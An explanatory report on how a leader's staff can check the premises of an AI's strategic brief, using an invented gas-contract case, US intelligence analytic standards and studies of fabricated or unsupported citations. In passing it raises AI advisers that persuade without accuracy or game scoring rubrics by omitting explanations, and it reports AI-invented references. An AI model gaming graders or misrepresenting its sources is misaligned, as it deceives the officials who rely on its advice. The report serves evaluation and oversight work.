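# Checking the verifiable premises of AI strategic recommendations

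## What can be checked in a strategic recommendation from an AI?

A strategic recommendation is advice on a large decision that is hard to reverse, such as whether to impose sanctions or sign a long supply contract. Leaders have long taken such advice from civil servants, intelligence analysts and consultants, and they now also take it from AI systems. These are mainly large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can turn thousands of pages into a reasoned brief.

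The leader who reads the brief often cannot tell whether its conclusion is right, but some of the premises behind it are easier to check. For example, a brief may state the level of the country's gas stocks last month, and an official can call to find out whether the figure is correct. Such checks don't test the conclusion itself, so the leader still has to decide how much to trust it when only its premises have passed a check.

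The *recommendation* is the course of action the AI advises. A *premise* is any statement the recommendation rests on, whether a fact, a description of a source, an estimate or an assumption. The *synthesis* is the final weighing that turns the premises into a recommendation. A premise is *verifiable* if the leader's staff can test it against evidence independent of the AI in the time available. Verifiability therefore depends on the staff and the deadline as well as the statement. For example, a claim that would take an engineer a month to check is not verifiable if the decision is due in a week. Asking the same AI whether it is sure does not count as a test, because its answer is not independent evidence.

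### AI advice in government

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, announced at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and plans to put AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software. Ellis said that the coworkers "won't do the thinking" for analysts but will help to draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Those standards are the profession's rules on sourcing, uncertainty and argument, which a directive called ICD 203 sets out for American agencies. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

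Accounts differ on how much of the first report was human work. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says it was produced with no human involvement, while the host's summary, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, calls it "AI-assisted". The difference matters for checking because an analyst who wrote a report with AI help can explain why they included one source and left out another. If no analyst took part, a reader with that question has only the text and whatever log the software kept.

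The plan to compare drafts with tradecraft standards is also limited. Software can flag a judgment that lacks a source or a stated degree of uncertainty, but a draft can pass that comparison and still rest on a source who was wrong.

Other governments have involved AI more directly in decision-making. The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE Government*. By September 2026 the cabinet had 32 AI advisers. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* describes them as assessing the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject and presenting recommendations drawn from approved inputs and sources. As official announcements, these are better evidence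 of what the government intends than of how ministers use the advice.

Officials tend to answer worries about such systems by saying that a human makes the final decision. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, Ratcliffe (2026), who directs the CIA, promised that the agency would take "smart risks" with new technology and added that "only people can decide which path to follow". Leaving the decision to people still leaves open what they can base it on when the brief covers more material than anyone in the room has read.

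### A gas contract

In an invented case, a prime minister must decide whether to sign a ten-year gas contract now or wait a year. Signing costs 100 units. Waiting costs 80 if the country's gas supply holds and 160 if a political dispute leads to a cut. An AI puts the chance that the dispute escalates at 0.5 and the chance of a cut, given escalation, at 0.8, and it expects no cut otherwise. These figures give waiting an expected cost of 112, so the AI advises signing. The AI's brief contains 200 factual claims, and the prime minister has a small staff and little time.

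### Why the conclusion resists a direct check

The prime minister cannot wait to see how things turn out, because the contract runs for ten years and even the year of waiting has to pass before anyone knows whether supply held. Policies designed by people have the same problem. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, describes a £3.7 billion British reform of 2014 that split the probation service, handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid the companies by results. Data on reoffending take two years to arrive, and nobody can attribute them to a particular company, so the Ministry of Justice was paying for a result it could not adequately measure. It had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits, but ending the contracts early cost taxpayers a further £467 million. Gilbert most regrets the lack of an early signal that would have let an official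 see the reform going wrong and step in.

Even when the outcome is known, it proves little about a single piece of advice. Suppose the prime minister waits and supply holds. The AI gave that result a chance of 0.6, so the result does not refute the estimate. It also does not show that waiting was wise. Acting to protect supply may still have been the better choice, just as insuring a house can be sensible even if the house is never damaged.

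*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) models a government that makes choices and an opposition that recommends alternatives. An outside observer sees the consequences of the government's choice, but sees those of the opposition's proposal only when the two coincide. If each side picks what looks best on its own information, the observer can never tell from this data whether the country would have done better by following the opposition.

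The gas decision is slightly easier to check than the one in Babichenko's model, because if the prime minister signs, the news will still report whether the dispute escalated and whether other buyers lost their gas. But signing may itself calm or inflame the dispute, and nobody will see what terms would have been on offer a year later. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) lists among the features of a strategic problem that the action helps shape the outcome by which people later judge it, that feedback is delayed, and that no answer is objectively correct at the time of choice.

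People within a government also disagree about what a good outcome is. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) point out that a state may pursue security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its leaders' political survival all at once, so defining success is partly political. Other states also hide or deliberately misrepresent their intentions.

The last difficulty is that the adviser may know more than its reader, as has always been true in intelligence work. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes how decision-makers delegate both observation and interpretation to intelligence analysts, because no policymaker can sit in on another country's deliberations. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* observes that the finished document usually omits the alternative hypotheses and source biases the analyst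 considered. It proposes that AI tools record each step, so that the reader receives a searchable log of the analysis instead of a finished summary. Staff would then have more to inspect, but they would still need someone able to judge the steps.

Readers who cannot see the evidence judge a recommendation by how convincing it sounds, which is a poor guide when the text comes from an AI. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note in the CIA's journal that gives its author's own views, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that the systems produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. Pfaff adds that current tradecraft has no answer for how to validate a machine's judgments. The problem may last, because it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true, as Forethought's *What's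 Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) notes. Developers who train a system on the easier measure may get an adviser that is persuasive but not accurate.

Because verifying the outcome in advance is often impossible, Pozniak and Sania recommend that evaluators examine the intermediate steps and break large tasks into parts where someone can meaningfully assess a claim. Whether a system cited its evidence accurately is easier to check than whether it "solved" a foreign-policy problem. Few researchers in this field have studied even the easier questions. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 publications, mostly by title and abstract, and found only 12 that bore on the evaluation of AI in statecraft. Five evaluated it directly, and the other seven used strategy games such as *Diplomacy* as a proxy. Governments may hold classified evaluations that such a search would miss.

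### Sorting the gas brief

The same advice applies to a single brief. The statements in it, plus one it leaves unwritten, fall into seven kinds, and a small staff can do much more about some kinds than others. The examples and effort figures below are illustrative.

| Kind | Example from the gas brief | What staff can do | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Gas storage stood at 70 per cent on 1 October | Look up the storage operator's own figures | Minutes |
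| Source description | The account of stalled talks comes from a diplomat who attended them | Open the cable; ask the foreign ministry who was in the room | Minutes to days |
| Intermediate estimate | Waiting costs 160 in the event of a cut; the chance of escalation is 0.5 | Compare the cost with market prices; ask other forecasters about the probability | Hours to days, for a partial answer |
| Assumption | Signing costs 100 whatever happens in the dispute | Have lawyers read the contract; study how the seller behaved in past disputes | Days, for a partial answer |
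| Inference | The talks have stalled, so escalation is as likely as not | Follow the step and look for other explanations | Hours, for a partial answer |
| Value judgment | The government should choose the lowest expected cost | Put the choice openly to the prime minister | Little, but no evidence can settle it |
| Unstated claim of completeness | No missing fact or third option would change the advice | Search for omissions | No natural end |

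The 200 factual claims consist of facts and source descriptions, most of which can be verified. If each takes a quarter of an hour to check, the full set takes 50 hours, which is more than a working week for one official and may be more than the deadline allows. A source description can also be accurate when the source is wrong. Staff may confirm that the diplomat attended the talks and called them stalled, but the diplomat may have misjudged how the talks were going.

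An intermediate estimate is a number or probability that the AI derives on the way to its recommendation, and some are much easier to test than others. Traders quote prices for gas delivered next winter, so the energy ministry can calculate its own figure for the cost of a cut and compare it with the AI's 160. There is no market price for the risk that this dispute escalates, but staff can check how often similar disputes escalated, or collect probabilities from people who have not read the brief. If those cluster around 0.2, that is important for the prime minister to know, but it doesn't show that the AI's estimate of 0.5 is wrong.

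This is a problem because the case for signing depends on the probabilities. All 200 factual claims could be true even if the chance of escalation is far from 0.5, and a staff that spent its whole week checking the claims would not have tested that estimate.

Some assumptions matter far more than others. One of the AI's assumptions is that there will be no cut without escalation. If that is false, cuts are more likely than the AI assumed, waiting looks worse, and the case for signing is stronger. Another is that signing costs 100 whatever happens, which requires the contracted gas to keep flowing during the dispute. If the seller can stop deliveries anyway, the government may pay for a long contract and then also pay crisis prices, and signing could become the worse option. An assumption whose failure would overturn the conclusion is a *linchpin assumption*. Having a lawyer spend an afternoon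 checking the assumption about deliveries is a better use of time than spending a quarter of an hour on each of most of the 200 claims.

Inferences connect an argument's premises to its conclusion. Anyone can confirm that 0.5 times 0.8 is 0.4, but staff cannot look up whether stalled talks imply a one-in-two chance of escalation. Talks also stall when both sides are waiting for an election or when the lead negotiator falls ill. Staff can investigate these explanations and may find the inference weaker or stronger than it seemed.

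The value judgment is easy to miss because it takes the form of arithmetic. Choosing the lowest expected cost treats a certain loss of 112 as equal to a gamble with the same average, even though a bad outcome of the gamble would leave homes cold in January. A government that dreads a supply cut would pay extra to avoid one, while one that expects to need less gas in ten years might pay extra to stay free of the contract. Evidence cannot settle which of these the prime minister should prefer, but staff can at least make sure that the prime minister makes that choice rather than the AI.

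The whole brief also depends on the unstated claim that nothing important is missing. The AI compared two options but did not mention a two-year contract or a purchase of extra storage, and checking the 200 claims would not reveal that omission. Pfaff's main worry is that generative AI affects how people frame a problem and which options they construct, before they reach any conclusion. An approved list of sources, like the one behind the Emirati system, lets officials inspect what went in, but it does not reveal a decisive fact in a document outside the list. Staff who find an omission learn much more than staff who search and find none, because those who find none may have looked in the wrong places.

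The verifiable premises in the gas brief are nearly all of the facts, most of the source descriptions, and some of the estimates and assumptions. The escalation probability, the looser inferences, the attitude to risk and the choice of what to include remain part of the synthesis, where the AI's judgment still replaces the prime minister's.

### Redoing the analysis and judging the record

A prime minister who wants more than a check on premises might ask a second team to answer the same question from scratch, using its own evidence. This would test the synthesis, which fact-checking does not. But it requires time and expertise, and the prime minister turned to an AI because those were lacking. If the second team advises waiting, contradicting the AI, the prime minister still has to find out whether they disagree about a premise or about how to weigh the considerations, and which one.

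Analysts can lose their independence by reading the AI's brief first, because they may adopt its two options without noticing. A second AI system is far cheaper than a second team, but Pozniak and Sania warn that shared vendors and common model families can create correlated failures, so two systems may agree because they make the same mistake.

The prime minister might instead ask how good the AI's advice has been in the past. A track record is evidence of the adviser's overall judgment, including the parts that no one can inspect, but it is hard to assemble. Babichenko considers scoring rules that assign a number to each round, based on the choice, advice and outcome, and then average the numbers over many rounds, with both sides trying to win. If the government and its rival commit themselves at the same time, some scoring rule identifies the better-informed side in the long run. If one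 of them moves after seeing the other's choice, no scoring rule does so in general. However, a scoring rule can identify the better-informed side when there is one safe option and one risky option and the adviser speaks first, a case that resembles the gas decision.

The test still takes a long run of decisions, and a prime minister signs very few ten-year gas contracts. It can also make the decisions it measures worse. For simultaneous choices between two options, Babichenko proves that no scoring rule can both identify the better-informed side and secure more than half of the welfare that the best decisions would bring, and choosing by coin toss already secures half.

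An AI adviser adds a complication because developers keep changing it. Pozniak and Sania therefore argue that one strong result is not enough and that evaluation has to continue over time. The system that recommended the first gas contract will probably be out of service long before the contract's ten years are up, so its record will be that of a model nobody still uses.

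## What do intelligence agencies require analysts to show about sources and confidence?

Intelligence analysts often write for readers who cannot test their conclusions, and American agencies have formal rules on what analysts must disclose to such readers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, issued the current rules in two directives in January 2015. *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203) governs how analysts reason and express uncertainty, and *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) governs how they cite sources. ODNI wrote both for human analysts, but a prime minister's staff could demand the same disclosures from an AI.

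### How the rules came about

The effort to standardise the language of uncertainty goes back to Sherman Kent, a CIA official who published "Words of Estimative Probability" in 1964. The article discussed what analysts should mean by words such as "probable". It dealt with how likely an event is and did not discuss confidence, as researchers at the National Intelligence University noted in a 2019 study that ODNI (2024) later released. Agencies tried to fill this gap piecemeal. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with a percentage for the probability that a judgment was valid and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the source material, but it dropped the scheme. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction gave confidence levels without explaining them, and after the war that followed, a search failed to find the weapons.

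That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to pass the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004. The act requires evaluators to examine the tradecraft of intelligence products, including how well they express uncertainty. The first version of ICD 203, issued in 2007, required analysts to state their confidence and explain its basis, but it did not define the confidence levels. Senior readers found the resulting statements confusing, so in 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director at ODNI, directed that material for the President's Daily Brief state probability and confidence separately. The 2015 directive extended that rule to all the agencies.

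### The nine tradecraft standards

ICD 203 requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also meet nine tradecraft standards, which the last column of the table groups by what they help a reader check. This grouping is an interpretation and not part of the directive.

| Standard | What the analyst must do | What it helps a reader check |
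|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | Premises |
| 2. Uncertainty | Give likelihood and confidence, and explain what causes the doubt | Premises and synthesis |
| 3. Distinctions | Keep reported information apart from assumptions and judgments; state linchpin assumptions | Premises |
| 4. Alternatives | Assess other plausible hypotheses | Synthesis |
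| 5. Relevance | Address what the analysis implies for the reader | Neither directly |
| 6. Argumentation | Support a clear main message with evidence and coherent reasoning; acknowledge contrary information | Synthesis |
| 7. Change | Explain how the judgment differs from earlier ones, and why | Synthesis |
| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgment that the evidence allows, and state it precisely | Synthesis |
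| 9. Visuals | Use charts, maps or tables where they make the message clearer | Neither directly |

The standard on distinctions would change the gas brief most. In ICD 203, ODNI defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments as conclusions drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. By that definition, the AI's 0.5 for escalation is a judgment, but the cost calculation uses it as data. Analysts must also state any assumption that serves as a linchpin or bridges an important gap in the information, and explain what follows if it is wrong. The AI would therefore have to state its assumption that the contracted gas will keep flowing during a dispute. However, an author can state only the linchpins it has noticed, and finding them requires separate techniques.

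The standards on synthesis are harder to enforce. Staff can see whether a brief mentions that the talks may have stalled because of an election, but they must use their own judgment to decide whether the AI gave that explanation enough weight. Under the accuracy standard, analysts must not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. On the day of delivery, a reader can check whether a judgment names an event and a date clearly enough for someone to score it later, but nobody can yet tell whether it is right.

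ICD 203 also forbids analysts to shape an assessment to advocate a policy, whereas the gas brief is meant to advocate one. An American analyst working under the directive would estimate the risk of a cut and leave the choice of contract to the prime minister. The standards therefore cover the AI's estimates better than they cover the step from those estimates to "sign now". An adviser that both estimates and recommends can also adjust an estimate to suit its advice. Staff could make that harder by asking for the probabilities first, in a separate session that does not mention the contract.

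### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is an estimate of how probable an event is, and confidence is how strong the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate are. Suppose two analysts both put the chance of escalation at 0.5. One has studied forty similar disputes, of which twenty escalated. The other knows almost nothing about the subject and chose the middle of the scale. A new cable from the embassy should barely change the first analyst's estimate but could change the second's a lot. If the prime minister's adviser is like the second analyst, a week of further research may be better than deciding immediately.

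To express likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of terms, and ODNI strongly encourages them not to mix the sets.

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
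| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The AI's overall probability of a supply cut is 0.4, which counts as "unlikely". That word may reassure a reader whom "40 per cent" would alarm. It also covers too wide a range for this decision, from 0.20 to 0.45. Signing costs 100 units, while the expected cost of waiting is 96 if the chance of a cut is 0.20 and 116 if it is 0.45. The prime minister can't tell from the word alone which option is cheaper, and so needs the number as well. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece, calls for a new scale that would serve both readers and analysts better.

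ICD 203 has no such table for confidence. Analysts may base their confidence on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their own understanding of the topic. If they express it as a level, such as "high confidence", they must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that escalation is unlikely" may conclude that escalation is almost impossible, when the analyst means that good evidence supports a chance of about 40 per cent.

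Likelihood and confidence are still connected. In an example from the National Intelligence University study that ODNI released, an analyst can sensibly write that one imaginary country, Sylvania, will probably invade another, Freedonia, tomorrow and report moderate confidence. But calling the invasion almost certain and reporting low confidence makes no sense, because evidence that weak cannot support near-certainty. Staff can check an AI's brief for this mismatch without knowing anything about gas.

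### What a source citation contains

Under ICD 206, analysts must add a citation whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. Each citation gives the information's producer, title, date, page and classification, and a reference that lets a reader find it. It should point to the most original usable source, so an analyst who learned of the stalled talks from a newspaper summary of a government statement should cite the statement if it is available.

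A *source descriptor*, in the text or in the citation, explains what affects a source's credibility. It may cover the source's access to the events, motivation, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and the chance that someone is deceiving the analyst. ICD 206 also allows references for further reading, but analysts must list them separately and may not include them solely to show how widely they searched. Readers can then tell which documents support a judgment and which are only further reading. The same separation would be useful in briefs written by an AI, which can produce a long bibliography in seconds.

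ODNI strongly encourages, but does not require, a *source summary statement* about the evidence as a whole. It should cover the sources' strengths and weaknesses, identify the sources that matter most to the key judgments, and point out where sources corroborate or contradict one another. It becomes more important as the number of sources grows. The gas brief could have 200 accurate citations and still depend on one person for all its information about the seller's intentions, and a reader checking each citation separately might never notice.

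### A paragraph of the gas brief, rewritten

Suppose the AI's original paragraph reads: "Talks have stalled, so the dispute is as likely as not to escalate, and escalation would probably interrupt supply. The government should sign now." A version closer to the American standards might read:

> There is a roughly even chance (50 per cent) that the dispute will escalate within a year. Confidence in this judgment is low because it rests mainly on one diplomat's account and on few comparable disputes. The diplomat attended the September talks and reported that they ended without a date for another round. No second source confirms this, and the diplomat has long favoured the contract, which may bias the account. The seller may be preparing to escalate or waiting for its November election. New talks in December would suggest that it was waiting and would lower the estimate. If the dispute escalates,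 a supply cut is likely (80 per cent). The cost comparison assumes that the seller would keep delivering under the new contract during a dispute. If it would not, signing could cost far more than 100 units, and waiting could be the better choice.

The citation for the diplomat's account would give the embassy's name and the cable's reference number, title, date, page and classification. A source summary statement for the whole brief could add:

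> Most of the 200 factual claims concern prices and stocks and come from published statistics. Nearly everything about the seller's intentions comes from two cables by the same diplomat.

Staff can now ask the foreign ministry who else attended the talks, look up the election date and send the contract to a lawyer. The evidence for the 0.5 is no stronger than before, but the prime minister can now see how little there is.

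The rewritten paragraph no longer contains the instruction to sign. That advice belongs in a separate passage, along with the reason for choosing the lowest expected cost.

### Evidence on whether the standards work

Confidence levels have worked poorly in practice. According to the study that ODNI released, most agencies used the same three levels (high, moderate and low) but disagreed about the criteria for assigning them. All put most weight on the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Analysts also appeared to default to "moderate" for most products, so readers could learn little from that label. The 2015 directive did not end the confusion, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. The researchers asked colleagues to choose whether to improve the guidance,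 rebuild the concept, replace it or do nothing.

Scoring whole reports against ICD 203 has problems too. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether different people give the same report the same score. Their 15 raters had experience of marking essays and held or were studying for research degrees. After two hours of training, each rater scored the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a lightly adapted version of the scale that ODNI's evaluators use. The adapted version left out the standard on changes from earlier judgments because the reports had no predecessors.

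The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as raters agree more. By convention, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.60 or more are good. The correlation was 0.37 for a single rater's scores, 0.50 for the average of two raters' scores, 0.61 for three and 0.90 for all fifteen. The three-rater estimate was imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.42 to 0.80. It rose to 0.76 when the researchers dropped the standard on visuals, which raters applied very inconsistently.

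Marcoci and colleagues conclude that an agency needs at least three raters per report. If only one official reads the AI's brief and says it meets the standards, the prime minister should put little weight on that verdict, since another official might disagree. The reports in the experiment were simpler than real ones, because each problem included all the information needed to solve it. Raters who agree can also all be wrong, so the study doesn't show whether reports with high scores are well reasoned or reach correct conclusions.

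The raters complained of "box-ticking". Reports gained marks for placing information and assumptions under separate headings, even if the author had separated them badly. One rater described a report that scored highly although it did not address the question. Another objected that a report could earn a "fair" for giving a probability without explanation, but lose marks for giving one with a faulty explanation. An AI trained to maximise such scores could learn to leave out the explanations that a checker most needs.

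Tim van Gelder, whose research group ran the experiment, says the standards contain a great deal of accumulated wisdom but finds several faults in the rating scale. Raters score a report from 0 to 3 on most standards. For accuracy they choose between "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which have no numbers, so a simple total leaves out the standard closest to the purpose of intelligence. Those labels also appear to describe how plainly a report states its judgment, not whether the judgment is right. Adding up the other scores also lets a report with terrible logic make up the marks elsewhere. One remedy is to require a minimum score for logic.

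Van Gelder also points out that the scale takes a lot of work to use. To judge whether a report covers the right assumptions and alternatives, a rater has to work out what they are, which can be as hard as writing the report. It may be quicker to search for specific faults and mark the report down for each one. That would suit a prime minister with a small staff, although how far they can trust a search that finds no faults depends heavily on the searcher's skill.

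Mandel and Tetlock (2018) make a broader criticism in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*. They argue that tradecraft norms grew out of the views of prominent insiders, are only loosely based on the science of judgment, and have not been systematically tested. They suggest that some current practices may even lower the quality of analysis, but they offer this as hypotheses to test.

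Supporters reply that the standards impose discipline where intuition fails. Cardillo wrote in 2010 that ICD 203 brings rigour to the agencies' work and holds analysts and managers accountable for results. War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition*, which urges American army intelligence to adopt the standards, argues that they counter cognitive biases and can work even in fast-moving operations. There is also some evidence that the scale measures more than form, because in another study by van Gelder's group, its scores broadly matched the assessments of the group's own experts, who used a different method.

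The standards help a reader check premises, whether or not they make analysts more accurate. When a brief states its linchpin assumption, a lawyer can examine that assumption even if the brief's conclusion is wrong. Well-sourced analysis sometimes does reach wrong conclusions, and the American estimate on Cuba in September 1962 is a famous example.

### When the author is an AI

ODNI's main directive on AI, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, leaves analytic bias to ICD 203 and its guidance, so agencies worried about bias in an AI's analysis must turn to standards written for people. In March 2026, Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* reported that ODNI was developing a new policy framework and standards to speed the use of AI.

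Schlickenmaier and Edmondson, both writing in 2026 in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, disagree about which danger is greater. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier warns that the agencies may become obsolete unless they change their policies and investments to suit generative AI. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, worries more about what speed does to judgment. Edmondson argues that digital platforms that reward fast, readable output can gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely appears as an immediate error. If Edmondson is right, compliance with ICD 203 will be weaker evidence of careful work when an AI writes the brief. An AI can supply a source descriptor, an alternative hypothesis and a list of indicators for every paragraph in seconds, whether or not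 any of them affected its conclusion.

The rules on sources have changed more than the rules on reasoning. ICD 206 tells agencies to report new types of source that don't fit its citation format so that ODNI can issue guidance. In December 2024, ODNI issued ICS 206-01, a standard for citing generative AI. According to Federal News Network, it applies to all kinds of analysis, not just open-source reports. A Pangea Research guide for practitioners explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source. Analysts must give enough detail about the tool for a reader to judge its output, including the version, prompt, settings and accuracy rate, because the same model can produce different results under different prompts.

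Pangea Research compares a model's training data to a human source's access, and the model's accuracy rate to the source's reliability. The comparison works well for a tool with one narrow job, such as counting gas tankers in satellite images, because someone can measure how often the tool is right. It works less well for the gas brief, where the AI supplied some of the material and wrote the analysis. Leaders delegate both observation and interpretation, as Martin noted, but a citation mainly helps a reader check the observation. From a note with the model's version and prompt, staff would learn which software produced the 0.5 for escalation, but not why the figure was 0.5.

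An AI author may be unable to meet the demand for the most original source. Suppose it writes that sellers in such disputes usually restore supply within a month. It may have read this in a retrieved document, absorbed it from training text it cannot identify, or worked it out from other claims in the brief. Staff can open a retrieved document, and they can check a claim the AI worked out if they have the calculation, but they have nothing to open if the claim came from training. An AI author should therefore label each claim with its origin, and staff should treat a claim from training as unsourced until they find a document that supports it.

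Agencies can also discard records too early for a decision like this one. ODNI requires them to keep a copy of short-lived sources, such as the transcript of a chat session, for at least a year. If a product has a stated time horizon, they must keep the source information for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. An agency could therefore discard the evidence behind a ten-year gas contract after five years. No one could rerun the prompt, either, once the developer had retired the model.

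It is less clear what a model's stated confidence means. ICD 203 lets analysts base confidence partly on their understanding of the topic, and a colleague can test that understanding by asking what evidence would change their minds. A language model may write "moderate confidence" because such reports usually contain the phrase. It will also answer the colleague's question fluently, but that answer may not reflect how it reached the estimate either.

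Staff can still test whether the likelihood and confidence terms carry information. To test likelihoods, they need many past forecasts from the same model to check whether events rated 80 per cent likely happened about 80 per cent of the time. To test confidence, they can give the model new evidence and see whether its low-confidence estimates move more than its high-confidence ones. They can also reword the prompt. If the estimated chance of escalation drops from 0.5 to 0.2 when the talks are described as "paused" instead of "stalled", the original figure deserves little confidence, whatever confidence level is given in the brief. A figure that stays at 0.5 is only weak evidence of reliability, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

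## How reliably can the facts and sources in an AI's brief be checked?

Even with a good citation, someone still has to check the source. Suppose the gas brief contains this sentence: "Storage stood at 70 per cent on 1 October, enough for 60 days of winter demand." Its footnote links to an article on an energy news site, and an official has 15 minutes to check whether the sentence is correct.

### One sentence, step by step

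The official first splits the sentence into its two claims, because a source may support only one of them. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, treats a source that supports one component of a claim as giving it only partial support. The checker must also preserve the claim's dates, conditions and denominator. The denominator matters here because some stored gas has to stay underground to maintain pressure, so a store at 70 per cent of its total capacity holds less usable gas than one at 70 per cent of its usable capacity.

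The news site copied the storage level from the storage operator's weekly report, so the official next looks for that report. If neither the operator nor a web archive has any trace of the report, somebody probably invented it.

If the report exists, the official then reads the passage instead of just searching for "70", because the 70 per cent might be last year's level or a neighbouring country's. In that case the figure would be misattributed, meaning that it appears in the report but describes something else.

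If the figure is right, the official checks how old it is. It is now December, and a cold November has brought storage down to 55 per cent. The sentence is still true because it gives its date, but a prime minister who reads it as current will overestimate the reserves.

The last check is on the source itself. The "60 days" comes from a consultancy that works for the gas seller. The consultancy did publish the estimate last week, but its client gains if the government worries about running out. The official therefore needs a second estimate from someone who did not rely on the first. *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (Kekatos, Curcă and colleagues, 2026) describes how easily a second source can fail to be independent. Its system treats a warning about malicious software as corroborated if a second source lists the same file. The researchers drew their test files from a public malware database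 and then looked them up in that same database, so a match was almost guaranteed and provided little corroboration.

### Invented sources

Two government reports from 2025 show that an invented source can get past everyone who is supposed to catch it. One, published by Australia's employment department in July, was a review by the consultancy Deloitte of the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside the colleague's field. The book and several other references did not exist, and the report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. After the *Australian Financial Review* reported the story, Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay part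 of its fee of about A$440,000. The department said the recommendations had not changed, but Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations with such foundations.

In May, an American commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., issued a report on children's health with more than 500 citations. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that seven of the cited studies did not exist. One researcher, credited as lead author on a paper about anxiety in teenagers, told them she had not written it. The White House blamed formatting problems and replaced the report.

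In both cases outsiders found the errors after publication. Rudge needed to know the field to find them, but the reporters mostly needed patience, so a prime minister's staff could do the same kind of checking.

Invented references are also spreading through the literature that an AI adviser might cite. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers in which the share with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Suspicion alone does not reliably identify fake references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, began with 464 suspect references and confirmed only 30 as invented after conservative checks by hand.

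The largest measurement for AI-written answers is Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch's *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), which tested 53,090 links supplied by ten AI systems. Between 5 and 18 per cent of the links did not open, depending on the system. A dead link may once have worked, so the researchers looked for each one in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted a link as invented if the archive had no copy either, which was the case for 3 to 13 per cent of all links. The archive misses some real pages, so some of those links may have been real.

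This kind of error is fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool that tests links and let them correct their own answers, confirmed broken links fell below 1 per cent. The tool could not classify roughly another 10 to 20 per cent of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. A brief that relies on subscription-only energy news would have many such links, which staff would have to open by hand.

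Software can also record what the AI did while it was writing. In Basu (2026), *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, the program that runs the AI signs a receipt for every search or page request, and the AI cannot forge one. On simulated answers with planted errors, this method caught 94.2 per cent of references to searches that never happened. Where no receipts existed, reopening every cited link caught 78.4 per cent of invented addresses. A receipt proves that the AI fetched the operator's report, but the AI may still have misread it.

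### Real sources that do not support the claim

Working links are a poor sign of accurate claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer research questions with cited reports, and an AI judge compared each claim with the page it cited. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and more than 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic. Yet the cited page supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims, depending on the model.

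Those figures may be somewhat harsh. The judge failed a claim if the evidence was absent or uncertain, as well as when the source contradicted it. The software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. Even so, Onweller and colleagues found that a smaller share of claims was supported when two models could do more research. When GPT-5.4 could make up to 150 searches and page requests instead of 2, the share fell from 79 to 17 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 80 to 58 per cent. The links still worked and stayed on topic throughout.

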